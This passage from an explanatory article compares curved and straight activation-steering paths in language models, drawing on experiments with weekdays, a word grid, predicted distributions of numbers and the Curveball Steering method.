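Part of the curved path's advantage comes from how it was constructed. It passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so the model can be expected to answer "Wednesday" and "Thursday" at those points. The informative points are those between neighbouring answers, where the probability shifted steadily from one to the next. The reverse experiment is stronger evidence because its search started from outputs. However, it searched only within 32 of the 64 dimensions that the researchers had used to fit the activation curve, and the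 match for ages was modest.

The points between two days on the curve may represent uncertainty about which day is the answer, rather than a time between them, even when probability shifts steadily from Tuesday to Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found in the same model that moving a weekday's activation halfway to the next day's hardly changed the predicted time of day.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

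Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison with an arrangement of words that the model couldn't have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk on the grid. Given enough of the list, the model predicted words from neighbouring squares, and its activations formed a curved sheet. A single curve would not be enough, because there are many paths between opposite corners of the grid. Moving along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted row or column while leaving the other nearly constant, whereas straight paths again produced jumps.

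They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the decoded frames showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place, and then the car jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. The correlation between distances was 0.99 along the curves and 0.06 for straight lines. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations. The decoded frames are better evidence, since they come from the network's decoder.

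### Two beliefs about an average

The answers in those sums are words or whole numbers, but a model can also represent continuous quantities. *The Shape of Beliefs* tests this by giving Llama 3.2 1B lists of random numbers. After about 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the model's prediction for the next number closely matches that distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. As the mean increases from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations trace a smooth curve.

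To change only the predicted mean, the researchers moved last-layer activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the prediction had become much wider than it should have been. Moving the activations along the curve instead changed the mean and largely kept the width.

The algebra of softmax predicts no such widening for ideal distributions. The geometric mean of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100 is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The model's predictions must differ from this ideal, probably far from the mean. In a true normal distribution with a mean of 300, the number 700 is about 0.0003 times as likely as 300. If the model made it 0.02 times as likely instead, and likewise for 300 when the mean is 700, then 300 and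 700 would be about as likely as 500 at the midpoint. Small errors in the probabilities of unlikely numbers can therefore greatly change the distribution halfway along a path.

Wide predictions also occur without any intervention. When the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A straight path leaves the curve for a fixed standard deviation, but it may still pass near activations that the model produces when the evidence is mixed. The experiment doesn't show whether it does. Which path is "natural" depends on whether the aim is to change a settled belief or to imitate how the model updates on new evidence.

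Mean and standard deviation also failed to combine by addition. The researchers fitted one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the standard deviation, but adding the two did not correctly predict the activations for new combinations. This counts against the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis for these two properties, though each may have its own curved subspace. Other ways of splitting the activations might still be additive.

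Steering with probes gave a similar result. A probe that separated means of 300 and 350 worked for nearby means but less well for distant ones. Adding the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 also widened the prediction. Gradually changing the direction during steering kept the width stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### When a curved path helps

Methods for curved steering differ in how they find the path. Wurgaft and colleagues describe them in terms of a Riemannian metric, which defines the length of a small step at each point of the space. The best path is the shortest one under that metric. If the metric is the same everywhere, that path is a straight line.

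One alternative makes steps expensive where real activations are rare. In its simplest form, the cost of a step is its length multiplied by

1 / √(α·density + β)

where α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step costs about 1 where the density is 1, and 10 where there are no real activations. Going halfway round a circle is 1.57 times as long as going straight across, so the curved path is much cheaper if the middle is empty. Another alternative sets the cost by how much a step changes the model's output, which is the idea behind the reverse experiment.

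*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) can steer activations along curved paths without fitting a curve through ordered answers. The method collects activations with and without a behaviour and compares every pair x and y using the polynomial (x · y + γ)^p, where p is 2 or 3. This is equivalent to extending each vector with products of its own coordinates. A straight line in the extended space can correspond to a curved path among the original activations. The method takes a step along such a line, estimates the matching activation, and adds back the part of the original activation that the extended space did not represent. With p = 1, it reduces to ordinary linear steering.

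They tested the effect of curvature on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere in 512 dimensions. On strongly curved spheres, the curved method stayed up to three times closer to the surface than linear steering. Its advantage shrank on flatter spheres, as geometry predicts, because a straight line between nearby points is already close to the surface there. For points 1 apart, the gap between the line and the surface is about 0.13 on a sphere with a radius of 1, and about 0.001 on their flattest sphere, which has a radius of 100.

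In two small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, Raval and colleagues report better results than linear steering for several behaviours, such as power-seeking, and substantial improvements for many, though not all, emotional traits in open-ended replies. They attribute the gains to curvature, which they estimate by training VAEs on the activations and dividing the learned distance between two points by the straight-line distance between their latent vectors. Many of the ratios were well above 1, but that alone doesn't establish curvature. Without a correction for scale, a generator that multiplied every latent vector by 5 would give a ratio of 5 even though the space it describes is flat.

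Straight paths are adequate when the model represents a concept approximately as a direction. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bigelow and colleagues, which found that in such cases the log-probability of the concept rises in proportion to the steering strength. A curved method needs enough activations to estimate the curve's shape, and can fit noise if it has too few.

### Concepts without an order

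Curved paths have worked most clearly for concepts with a known order or layout, where the researchers had labelled examples of every value and could read the result from a single next token. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, flattery and persuasion are untested and likely to show subtler effects on the output, and they leave whole sentences to future work. The language models were all open and had at most 14 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues found sharper jumps in larger models, so straight paths may behave differently in the much larger ones now in use.

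Many concepts have no order for an interpolation to follow. *The Shape of Beliefs* gives cats, dogs, horses and raccoons as an example of categories with no continuity between them. A researcher could still draw a smooth curve through their average activations, but would have to choose arbitrarily whether the path from cats to horses passed through dogs.

A path based on density doesn't need such a choice, but it may not help either. If the activations for cats and horses form two separate clusters with nothing between them, density is about equally low everywhere in the gap, so the path is close to a straight line. The same is true for two prompts on unrelated topics, unless other real activations connect them.
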